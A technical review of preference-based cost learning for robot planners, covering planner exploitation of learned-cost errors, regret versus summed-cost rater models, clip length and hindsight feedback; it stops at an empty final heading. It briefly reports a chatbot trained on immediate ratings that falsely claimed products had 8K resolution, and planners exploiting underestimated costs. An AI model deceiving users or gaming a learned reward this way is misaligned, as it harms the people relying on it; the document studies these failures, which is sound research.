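A test pair compares the fitted costs of two trajectories that other controllers produced, so an error affects the result only if it is large enough to reverse their order. A planner searches over every trajectory it can produce, choosing two forces at each of 15 steps, or 30 numbers in total, to minimise the fitted cost. This favours trajectories whose cost the fit underestimates. If 256 plans had the same true cost and their fitted costs had independent standard normal errors, the fit would underestimate the cost of the chosen plan by 2.8 units on average.

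Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this effect in simulated robots. Their planner belongs to the same family as Nav2's. It tries 256 random variations on a plan from a policy that imitates the training data, gives more weight to those that score well on a learned reward, and executes the first action of the weighted average. Gentle search weights the variations almost equally, while hard search gives most of the weight to the few with the best scores. The planner predicts outcomes with the simulator itself, so its predictions have no model error.

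With 500 formula-generated labels, switching from gentle to hard search reduced the true reward by 29% when a robot arm had to open a drawer and by 54% when it had to slide a plate. With 2,000 labels, hard search no longer reduced the true reward on the drawer task, but the loss on the plate task grew to 67%. For a simulated running robot, switching to hard search reduced the true reward by 45% when the planner used a reward learned from crowd workers' labels, but increased it by 11% when the planner used the true reward. Across the experiments, the learned rewards predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out labels correctly.

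A short horizon can hurt performance even when the reward has no errors. Hard search on the true reward reduced a hopping robot's performance by 31%, because the robot usually fell over later in the run, beyond the 20 steps that each plan covered.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can lose by trusting a learned score. In terms of costs, and relative to the average of the candidate plans,

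true saving ≥ predicted saving − σ × s

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fitted cost's error across the candidate plans, so an error that is the same for every plan has no effect. The planner's selectivity is measured by s. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of n plans, s = √(n/k − 1). With 256 plans, s is 1 if the planner uses the best half and about 16 if it uses only the best one. The possible loss therefore grows quickly as the planner uses a smaller share of the plans. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the fitted costs, no choice of weights can guarantee a saving.

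Bakshi and Bose estimated σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's candidates and used the estimate to limit the search. Held-out accuracy does not measure σ, because the held-out pairs come from the training data. With the limit, the robot arm kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's performance on the two tasks. This was the safest fix they tested, but it was too cautious where search would have helped. Collecting labels on the planner's own trajectories helped most.

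More labels may not solve the problem if they all come from similar behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used more than 52,000 formula-labelled pairs for each of three simulated robot tasks and trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
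|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell. This matched the true reward in front of the face, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the head. Policies that moved the spoon there failed the task but scored higher on the learned reward than successful policies, so poor policy training did not cause the failures.

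Better preference prediction can still help. In four simulated control tasks with formula-generated labels, *ResponseRank* (2025) tested a fitting method that uses the strength of preferences as well as their direction. The method generally predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one, and the resulting policies also improved. Checking accuracy helps catch a bad cost function, but one that predicts well still has to be tested in the planner.

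### Forty labels instead of 300

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels by choosing the pairs more carefully. They used the same masses and a similar formula, with a stricter settling distance of 0.05. Clips and plans were 30 steps long, and the cost included a terminal cost. Unlike in the earlier study, both clips in a pair had to start from the same state.

Each method began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more, one at a time, refitting the cost after every answer. The first method picks from a pool of 280 unlabelled pairs. It selects the pair with the highest value of

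(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × (distance from the nearest labelled pair + distance between the two clips)

where P is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip. The first factor is 0.5 for a pair the model can't decide and 0.05 for one it predicts with 95% confidence.

The second method creates new pairs of trajectories. It looks for a starting state far from all earlier ones, and from there runs both the current learned planner and a controller picked at random from a collection that includes earlier versions of the planner. The formula then compares the two trajectories. The comparisons therefore include the planner's own behaviour, as in the remedy that worked best for Bakshi and Bose. However, the method has no way to explore other kinds of behaviour, so it can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

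El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared both planners, from 200 starting states, with one that learned from all 300 labels. The pool-based planner settled in 8.5 steps on average, against 8.9 for the planner with 300 labels, and its slowest run took 13 steps instead of 17. It was better according to the formula in 101 of the 200 cases, so the two were about equally good. The planner from the second method averaged 9.6 steps but was better in 98 cases. In 61 of those, the settling times were equal and it was better because it used less force.

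The count of 40 leaves out some of the information the method used. After each new label, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost twice and kept the version whose planner had the shorter worst settling time over 10 test runs. They acknowledge that, in practice, a person would have to compare the two planners. That would add 20 comparisons and bring the total to 60, still a fifth of 300.

### Searching controller settings by preference

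Zhu and colleagues avoid the gap between prediction and control by having the rater compare complete runs. The first author, not a formula, was the rater in both of their case studies. Their algorithm, GLISp, first tries 10 random combinations of controller settings. The rater compares each new run with the best one so far. GLISp then fits a smooth function over the settings that agrees with these comparisons, and next tries a combination where the function is low and few earlier trials are nearby. Each case study took 50 simulated runs and 49 comparisons.

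For the chemical reactor, the search covered the step length, the planning horizon, and the weight on changes in coolant temperature. It chose steps of 0.31 hours and a horizon of 26 steps. An automatic search with a hand-written scoring formula chose steps of 0.25 hours and the same horizon, and the two controllers performed similarly. The automatic search also used 50 runs, not counting those needed to develop the formula.

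GLISp returns a controller whose run the rater has already seen and preferred, so it can't exploit an error in a learned cost as a planner can. But every new combination of settings requires another run, and some runs may be unsafe. Zhu and colleagues tuned three settings for the reactor and five for a car, far fewer than the 24 weights Krupa and colleagues fitted.

Researchers have since tried to make the search safer and faster. In *C-GLISp* (2021), the same researchers let the rater also label a run as infeasible or unsatisfactory. On the hardest of three mathematical test problems, with a formula as the rater, C-GLISp ended with a feasible solution in 96 of 100 attempts, compared with 66 for GLISp and 33 for preferential Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method. However, GLISp's feasible solutions were typically closer to the optimum. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller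 Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that Coutinho and colleagues used a newer form of preferential Bayesian optimisation on simulated controllers and satisfied the user's preferences faster than random search did. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues first searched with an approximate numerical score, then asked a simulated car passenger for comparisons. A search using preferences alone took 10 to 15 comparisons to match the quality reached in the first phase.

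### Learning the dynamics as well

All of these planners had a model of the dynamics from the start. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, learned the dynamics from data and the reward from comparisons. Their planner samples many action sequences, predicts the outcomes, keeps the best few and samples again around them. After several rounds it carries out the first action and replans. The rater compares predicted trajectories from all these rounds, good and bad, so the robot doesn't have to perform them. The rater was again a formula that made no mistakes, and it skipped pairs that were nearly equal.

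Liu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, a leading method that learns without a dynamics model. With 60 comparisons in a simple maze, their planner reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. With two demonstrations, the planner needed only 18 runs. When the robot saw the maze only as images, the planner succeeded in 25% of attempts, or 69% with 10 demonstrations, and PEBBLE never succeeded. In a simulated itch-scratching task with 80 comparisons, the planner's average cost was 27 after 8 training runs, compared with 46 for PEBBLE after 100.

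These counts leave out the data for the dynamics model. In the simple maze, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 trajectories before the 30 training runs, while PEBBLE used 150 before its 200 runs. The new method therefore needs more data for a single user, 1,030 trajectories against 350. It becomes worthwhile if the same robot serves many people, since the dynamics don't depend on their preferences. Even if PEBBLE could also reuse its first 150 trajectories, both methods would need 1,150 trajectories for five users.

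Knowledge of the dynamics can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to predict how states change, then learned the reward from the network's internal representation. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method performed as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500.

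### What a formula can stand in for

Formula-generated labels let researchers calculate exactly how far a planner falls short of the true objective. Theiner and colleagues simulated a passenger for this reason, since nobody can write down a real passenger's objective. Using a formula also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. In Krupa and colleagues' second study, for example, the planner was too gentle, and inconsistent raters can't be the cause.

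Labels computed from a formula can't show how people judge. If summed costs generate the labels and the fitted model also assumes summed costs, a good result shows that the fitting procedure works, but not whether the model suits real raters. Settling time is a harder test, but it also depends only on what happens within the clip. Neither formula would penalize a delivery robot for ending its clip in front of a blocked corridor. A researcher could add a penalty for the coming delay, but that would assume that raters notice it, which has yet to be established.

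The number of labels may not carry over to people either. Bakshi and Bose labelled 500 drawer pairs that their formula had also labelled. They found 13–18% of the pairs too close to call, and on the rest their answers agreed with the true ranking about 98% of the time. The formula, which was designed to make random mistakes, agreed 86–88% of the time on the full set of 2,000 pairs. Yet under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs with the human labels and in 9 of 20 with the formula's. This may be because the formula made more mistakes on close pairs, which gave the fit some information about the size of the differences. But on the plate task the human labels did less damage than the formula's, so this can't be the full explanation.

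## Studies of what people judge when they compare short clips

Knox and colleagues introduced their regret model with a drawing of two clips, where the choice between them depends on whether people look past the end of a clip. Both show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash already looks likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a cost of 5, a crash has a cost of 100, and the second driver could not have done better than a scrape. The summed cost is 0 for the first clip and 5 for the second, so a rater who judges by summed cost prefers the car that is about to crash. The regret is 100 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so a rater who judges by regret prefers the car that was scraped.

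Knox and colleagues suspected that most readers would prefer the second car. They are probably right, but the drawing can't show why. The second driver made better decisions, but the car also ended up in a safer place, so someone who looked only at the last frame would choose it too. To separate these explanations, researchers need many pairs of clips and raters whose cost functions they know.

### A delivery van on a grid

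In their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues taught the raters a set of costs, so the researchers knew what the costs were. They recruited the raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and had them steer a van around grids of cells. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock added $1 to the cost, and a coin reduced it by $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the drive.

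After this practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips from one 10-by-10 grid and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of the 143 participants, they removed 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

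To choose the pairs, Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move clip and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted these by the differences in summed cost and in how much the cost-to-go changed during the clip. Then they sampled across both scales, including many pairs for which the two rater models predict different answers. The summed-cost model learned so badly from the 1,437 answers collected in this first stage that the researchers collected another 375 just to help it. In some of the new pairs, only one clip ended the job, and in others both did, but after different numbers of moves.

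### Predicting the answers

Because the true costs were known, only their overall scale had to be fitted before each model could predict the answers.

| Rater model | Average loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Summed cost | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted mixture | 0.548 |

The regret model clearly beats the summed-cost model, but neither predicts individual answers well. A loss of 0.573 is equivalent to always giving the actual answer a probability of about 56%. The pairs were deliberately hard, and every "same" answer adds a loss of at least 0.693 under any model. Allowing for a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to any of the models.

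The mixture fits a weight to each component of regret. With the weight on summed cost set to 1, the fitted weights are 0.94 for the cost-to-go at the end of the clip and 0.53 for the cost-to-go at the start. Pure regret would give all three a weight of 1, and pure summed cost would give the last two a weight of 0. So people accounted almost fully for where a clip left the van, but made only about half the allowance for a bad starting position that regret requires. When both clips start in the same state, the cost-to-go at the start cancels out, and these raters' judgments come very close to the regret model.

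Knox and colleagues also tested the influence of the future more directly by grouping pairs that had the same difference in summed cost. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups large enough to test.

### Driving with the learned costs

The researchers then hid the true costs, fitted new ones to the answers, and worked out the best way to drive under the fitted costs. They scored the result on the true costs, with 1 for optimal driving and 0 for random moves. With about 180 answers or more, both models always scored above 0.9. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached 0.9 more often. On 100 other grids with the same costs, the two models did equally well at some dataset sizes, but the summed-cost model fell short about twice as often as the regret model at others.

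This comparison includes the 375 answers collected to help the summed-cost model. With the first-stage answers alone, the regret model scored 0.999 and the summed-cost model scored −12.7, which is far worse than driving at random. That low score is weak evidence about how people judge. Removing only the pairs in which a clip ended early gave the same −12.7, so the likely cause is the constant cost per step, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. In simulations, leaving out clips that ended early also made the summed-cost model worse when its training answers came from a rater who judged perfectly by summed cost. The prediction losses are therefore better evidence about how people judge than the driving scores are.

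The result has influenced how some researchers simulate raters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its labels from complete trajectories because labels based on the summed cost of short clips don't match human judgments. However, a single answer about a long trajectory reveals little about which step was at fault.

### New raters and attempts to steer them

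In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge clips as a chosen model assumes, rather than fitting a model to their existing judgements. In each experiment they steered one group towards summed cost and another towards regret, and did not steer a control group. The table gives the share of answers that agree with each model's error-free ranking.

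| Method | Summed cost: control group | Summed cost: steered group | Regret: control group | Regret: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total or regret | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training on vans, then judging spaceships | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups also serve as a replication of the 2022 study. The group in the top row is probably the 2022 group itself, since it also has 50 people and 375 second-stage answers. The other three were new groups of 9 or 10 people, and regret matched the answers better in all three. Most of their clips consisted of random moves, so the 2022 result doesn't depend on choosing pairs on which the models disagree. However, the same team ran both studies and used largely the same task. Both clips in each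 pair also started in the same cell, so these groups can't distinguish people who judge by regret from people who add the cost-to-go at the end of the clip and ignore the start.

Showing people the numbers worked well even though nobody told them to use them. But it isn't practical, because computing a clip's total or regret requires the cost function the engineer is trying to learn. Training doesn't have this problem. One trained group learned to work out the "score so far", and the other learned to work out the "biggest possible final score". Both practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then followed their rule about 75% of the time.

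The training was less reliable on a new task, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and the costs were different. People who had learned the summed-cost rule still followed it, but those who had learned the regret rule matched regret no better than the control group. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated their ability to apply the rule lower (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition rather than arithmetic. The control group also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

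Rewording the question is the easiest method. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers about ten percentage points towards summed cost. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no measurable effect, as one would expect if people were already judging decisions.

In the van task, training raters to judge clips by summed cost made their answers fit the summed-cost model much better, but the costs learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than costs learned from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to ambiguities that summed-cost comparisons leave unresolved. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, these raters averaged 4.2 out of 7, while raters trained on regret averaged 6.3. Summed-cost training has a further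 drawback with a short-horizon planner, because raters who have learned to ignore what happens after a clip ends no longer supply the foresight that the planner lacks.

### When the learned cost is really an advantage

People's foresight can get into a cost function without the engineer noticing. If people judge by regret but the engineer fits summed costs, the fitted stage cost is an approximate advantage. Knox and colleagues (2023) suggest that this is why the summed-cost model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

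In the two-route example, route A costs 1 and then 1, and route B costs 0 and then 5. If the clips are one step long, a summed-cost rater prefers A with probability 0.269, and a one-step planner trained on such answers takes B. A regret rater prefers A with probability 0.953, because taking B's first step makes the whole trip cost 3 more. Given enough answers from regret raters, a summed-cost fit assigns B's first step a cost 3 higher than A's, so the one-step planner takes A.

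This can work even if raters have imperfect foresight. If they count a fraction w of the cost-to-go at the end of the clip, A's first step has a total cost of 1 + w and B's has 5w, so they usually prefer A as long as w is more than a quarter. The van raters' weight of 0.94 is well above that.

With an exact advantage, a longer planning horizon adds computation without changing how good the first action is. Optimal actions cost zero and all others cost more, so a plan of any length reaches the lowest possible total only if every action in it is optimal. Discounting does not change this, because it leaves zero costs at zero and positive costs positive.

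Errors in a fitted advantage can lead to a worse first action when the plan is longer. Suppose every fitted cost is within ε of the true advantage. A one-step planner picks an action whose fitted cost is no higher than that of the best action, so the true advantage of its choice is at most 2ε. For an N-step planner, the same argument limits only the total true advantage over the plan, to 2Nε, and the first action, which is the one the robot carries out, may account for all of it. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for a one-step planner and 4 for a 20-step planner. These are worst cases, and errors in a long plan often partly cancel, but minimizing the fitted cost favors plans whose costs are underestimated.

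Even an error that is the same for every action can cause problems. Suppose the delivery robot is at the right door and every step truly costs 1. Handing over the parcel takes one step and ends the task. Driving off and coming back first would add two steps. The true advantages are 0 for handing over, 2 for driving off and 0 for coming back. Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine a constant added to every cost, so suppose the fitted costs are all 1.1 too low.

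| Plan at the door | Fitted cost |
|---|---|
| Hand over the parcel | −1.1 |
| Drive off, come back | 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 |
| Drive off, come back, hand over the parcel | 0.9 − 1.1 − 1.1 = −1.3 |

A planner with a horizon of one or two steps hands over the parcel. A three-step planner prefers the last plan, so it drives off. When it gets back to the door, it faces the same choice, drives off again, and never delivers anything.

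The cause is a loop with a negative total cost, here −0.2 per round trip. Knox and colleagues studied such loops in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, with answers computed from regret. They compared choosing the action with the lowest fitted cost in each state with planning over the whole task. The two methods did equally well in all but 75 runs, so mistaking an advantage for a cost was usually harmless in these grids. The whole-task planner never finishes the task if some loop has a negative total, and always finishes if every loop has a positive total. This bias toward never finishing or always finishing correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs. The study did not test horizons between one step and the whole task, and Knox and colleagues could not explain why only some fits contain negative loops.

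Subtracting the fitted cost of the best action in each state removed the difference between the two methods. But Knox and colleagues advise against this correction, because it could change which behaviour is best if people actually judge by summed cost. Choosing the action with the lowest fitted cost has the same weakness, as B's first step shows.

Adding a terminal cost, the standard remedy for a short horizon, can also do harm here. If raters judge clips by advantage, their comparisons already include later consequences, and the terminal cost counts them again. Suppose one corridor costs 4 now and 3 later, and another costs 1 now and 5 later. The second is better, with a total of 6 against 7, so the advantages are 1 and 0. A one-step planner that adds the cost-to-go to the advantage gets 1 + 3 = 4 for the first corridor and 0 + 5 = 5 for the second, so it picks the wrong one.

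### How far the van results carry

Judging a van on a grid is very different from judging a robot arm or a car. The van makes three moves in four possible directions, while a person watching an arm may be judging smoothness, speed and how close it comes to someone's face. The van's costs also make looking ahead more important, since the $50 outcomes are much larger than the cost of a move. If the main complaint about a car ride is jerky braking, most of what matters may happen within the clip, and the two rater models would then largely agree. The researchers had also taught the raters the van's costs, and 93 of the original 143 participants were excluded from the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step.

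It is also unclear whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved. The original van task had no randomness, so the two were equivalent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Entering one was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. With 10 people per group, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers in the intended direction. The question meant to make people judge outcomes, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved them towards judging decisions instead. If raters do reward lucky outcomes, a planner trained on their answers may learn to take bad gambles.

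The most serious objection is that people have to know what the best behaviour is to judge regret. Knox and colleagues designed the van task so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find from most cells, and regret still predicted the answers better. But their raters had driven the van themselves. Someone who has never worked with a robot arm may not realise that a harmless-looking elbow position will leave it stuck two seconds later.

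Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a rater's mistaken belief can distort the learned cost. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it moves left, away from the treasure, and in the other it moves towards the treasure at twice the cost. A rater who thinks the left edge connects to the right edge will prefer the first clip, because it looks like a shortcut. If the edges don't connect and the learner assumes that the rater is well informed and judges clips by regret, it infers that the rater wants the robot at the left edge.

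Their alternative adds the rater's own estimate of the future, right or wrong, to the summed cost of the clip:

score(A) = summed cost(A) + V_rater(x_L)

They call this the bootstrapped return. The rater's estimate, V_rater, serves as a terminal cost. The learner fits the stage cost and V_rater separately, so in the treasure example the mistake is in V_rater and the stage cost stays correct. An engineer can then discard V_rater and compute a cost-to-go from the real dynamics. The model also covers raters who judge only by summed cost, for whom V_rater is zero.

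Comparisons cannot separate the stage cost from V_rater if both clips in every pair start in the same state, as El Hasnaouy and colleagues require. Potential shaping can then shift cost between the two without changing any of the raters' answers. An engineer who wants to replace a mistaken V_rater therefore needs comparisons between clips that start in different states.

Raters may also expect the robot to keep behaving as it does in the clip, rather than perfectly. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) assume this in the rater model in *SP3O*, which makes the judgment easier because raters only have to extrapolate from what they are watching. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) likewise argues that a learner should take into account which controller produced a clip. The van data can't show which expectation raters hold, because Knox and colleagues calculated every cost-to-go as if the van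 would drive perfectly after the clip. The difference is important when a clumsy controller produced the clips. If a clip ends with the robot entering a crowded lobby, raters may mark it down because they expect that controller to get stuck there. A better planner trained on their answers would then avoid a lobby it could have crossed easily.

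## Experiments that show raters more of the consequences

A rater who sees only a short clip has to guess what follows, and may guess wrong. The obvious remedy is to show a longer clip or tell the rater how things turned out. Few researchers have tested this on robots. Most experiments on clip length use computer-generated labels, and the best evidence on revealing outcomes comes from chatbots and text-based agents.

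### Longer clips

Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long raters took to compare them. Raters spent a while working out what was happening in very short clips. For longer clips, their time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true. Raters then answered the average question in three to five seconds. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. In a test on simulated robots with 700 labels generated by a formula, single frames worked much worse than clips. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game confuse raters.

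In later simulations, too, longer clips mostly helped when the number of answers was fixed. In *PEBBLE* (2021), multi-step clips gave a more useful signal than single steps. *LEMUR* (2026) compares clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps for a simulated running robot, with 300 answers from each scripted rater. The robot learned faster at first with the shorter clips but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while the robot trained on 50-step clips overtook it and kept improving. The benefit may level off, since *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) reports similar performance with clips of 50 and 200 steps.

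Fixing the number of answers favours long clips, because raters see far more behaviour. In the *LEMUR* test, 300 comparisons cover 30,000 steps if each clip has 50 steps, but only 600 if each has one. Assmus and colleagues instead fix N, the total number of steps that raters watch (here not the planning horizon). They bound the error in estimating a controller's average score from clips of L steps. With probability at least 1 − δ,

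error ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where γ is the discount factor, each step scores between 0 and 1, and ν is the largest possible error in the rater's forecast of what follows the clip. Longer clips shrink the forecast error but leave fewer clips to average over. Suppose γ is 0.99, the forecast can be off by 20, and the engineer wants 95% confidence. If raters can watch 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest for one-step clips. If they can watch a million, it is lowest for clips of about 370 steps. The bound ignores the time raters need to get their bearings in each new clip, which counts against very short ones.

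Assmus and colleagues also tried clips of 5 to 40 steps on a simulated running robot, and the best length rose with the viewing budget, as the bound suggests. However, their simulated rater's "forecast" was the actual score for the rest of the run, so the test can't show how much raters who don't know what comes next would benefit from longer clips.

Longer clips should help less when raters already look further ahead. Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 steps in 30 small grid worlds, fitting each rater model to labels that the same model had generated. With error-free summed-cost labels, longer clips clearly led to better driving, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between clip length and success. With error-free regret labels, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. A regret rater already considers what happens after the clip, so extending the clip adds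 little. The people in the van study judged more like regret raters, so longer clips may help less with real raters than with summed-cost labels, at least in tasks where people forecast well.

Longer clips also take more of the rater's time. The annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026), who marked events in computer-generated robot videos to a tenth of a second, needed about 24 times the length of the video. A one-minute video took them five to six times as long as a ten-second one. Choosing between two clips is much quicker, but showing the minute's delay behind the cleaning cart would still greatly reduce the number of comparisons. At three to five seconds per answer, a rater can compare 720 to 1,200 pairs of short clips in an hour, but at most 60 pairs of one-minute clips, even with both clips playing side by side. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*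 (2021) suggests letting raters adjust the clip length.

None of these experiments used a short-horizon planner, and none measured how people's judgments of the same robot behaviour change as the clips get longer.

### Telling raters how it turned out

A rater doesn't have to watch the whole minute to learn that the robot arrived late. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried giving raters this kind of information when training chatbots. Someone who rates advice right after hearing it has to predict how well it will work, and the prediction depends on what the adviser said. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not the advice is good. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values:

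- foresight value: the average benefit over the situations that the rater believes are likely
- hindsight value: the average benefit over the situations that a separate world model predicts

If the world model's input excludes the conversation, the chatbot's words can change the rater's beliefs without changing the model's predictions. The chatbot then gains nothing by misdescribing the products, even if the world model is wrong about them.

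In the main test, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's real benefit is −1 if they buy a product without the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training and supplied 10,000 comparisons. When this model rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the model learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating the advice, satisfaction and real benefit rose together.

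Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try the finished chatbots. Ten people tried each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
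|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, although one harmed them on average. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss bad advice. The evidence for training on people's hindsight ratings is less direct, because a language model supplied the training labels.

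### From shopping advice to robot motion

The van study suggests that raters of robot clips also forecast, so the fitted cost can reflect what they hope will happen after the clip ends. If a clip ends with the delivery robot moving briskly towards a blockage that raters can't see, they may prefer it, and the planner will learn to seek out such endings. Like the buyers' hindsight, a single fact shown under the clip, such as "arrived 55 seconds late", could correct this with little effort.

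A planner has less opportunity than a chatbot to influence its raters. Training adjusted the chatbot's words to please them, whereas a planner with a fixed cost function doesn't adapt to anyone's opinion. But if the engineer keeps collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour and refitting the cost function, each round could favour motion that looks better than it is. This repeated refitting was the most effective fix in Bakshi and Bose's experiments.

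The argument that errors in the world model are harmless does not carry over from chatbots to robots. What a chatbot says about a television doesn't change whether it has 8K resolution, but a robot simulator has to predict the consequences of the motion that the rater is judging, so its errors can favour one motion over another. If it overestimates wheel grip, fast cornering will look safe, raters will approve of it, and the planner will corner too fast. Simulating a delivery is also much harder than looking up a product feature, because the outcome depends on what the people in the building do.

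The engineer also has to decide which part of the fitted cost should account for the later consequences. If raters know the outcome but the model adds up only the stage costs within the clip, the fit has to spread the later delay over those steps. Fitting a terminal cost as well lets the model represent the delay separately, just as the bootstrapped return keeps the rater's forecast separate from the stage cost. This terminal cost depends on which controller drove after the clip ended, so the engineer should have the planner itself drive that portion and refit the terminal cost when the planner's behaviour changes.

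### AI judges that see the rest of the run

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how judgments change as more of the future becomes visible. The main judge was JEV, a commercial AI model that answers a yes-or-no question with a score from 0 to 1. JEV scored whether each of 2,849 actions had helped achieve the goal. The actions came from 167 runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "take mug". The researchers first showed JEV the run up to the action, then added the immediate result, and then more and more of what followed.

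Showing raters the immediate result moved each action by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking for its run. Showing them the whole run moved it by an average of 3.30 places from its original position. The runs averaged 17 actions, and randomly shuffling 17 actions would move each by about 5.7 places, so 3.30 is a large change.

In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back.

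| Action | Score from the run so far | With the immediate result | With the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug back out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At first, JEV gave the highest score to the action that looked most like finishing the job, and seeing the action's immediate result made the mistake worse. A slightly longer clip could similarly mislead a rater if it still stops before the consequence that matters. Seeing the whole run only partly corrected the error, since JEV still scored putting the cold mug away higher than taking it out again.

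The wording of the question also made a big difference. In a separate set of 462 runs, Liu and colleagues compared actions that achieved a subgoal with actions that changed nothing. When JEV received the whole run and judged whether each action had helped, the actions that achieved a subgoal scored 0.36 higher. When it judged whether the task would succeed after the action, the gap was only 0.05, because every action in a run shares the same outcome.

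The researchers then used these scores to train a small language model on the household tasks.

| Training signal | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 72.8% |
| Outcome plus "did it help?", from the run so far | 78.3% |
| Outcome plus "will it succeed?", from the run so far | 79.0% |
| Outcome plus "did it help?", from the whole run | 82.9% |
| Outcome plus "will it succeed?", from the whole run | 69.3% |

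Showing raters the whole run gave the best result when they were asked "did it help?" and the worst when they were asked which run ended better. On a simulated shopping task, "did it help?" with the whole run was again best, although the other question did no harm. An engineer who shows raters the outcome should therefore probably ask how much the behaviour in the clip contributed to it.

These results are for an AI model, and people may react differently. Most adults know without seeing the microwave that a mug has to be heated before it goes into the cabinet. Hindsight might help them more with a machine they have never used.

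### Leaving the foresight to the rater

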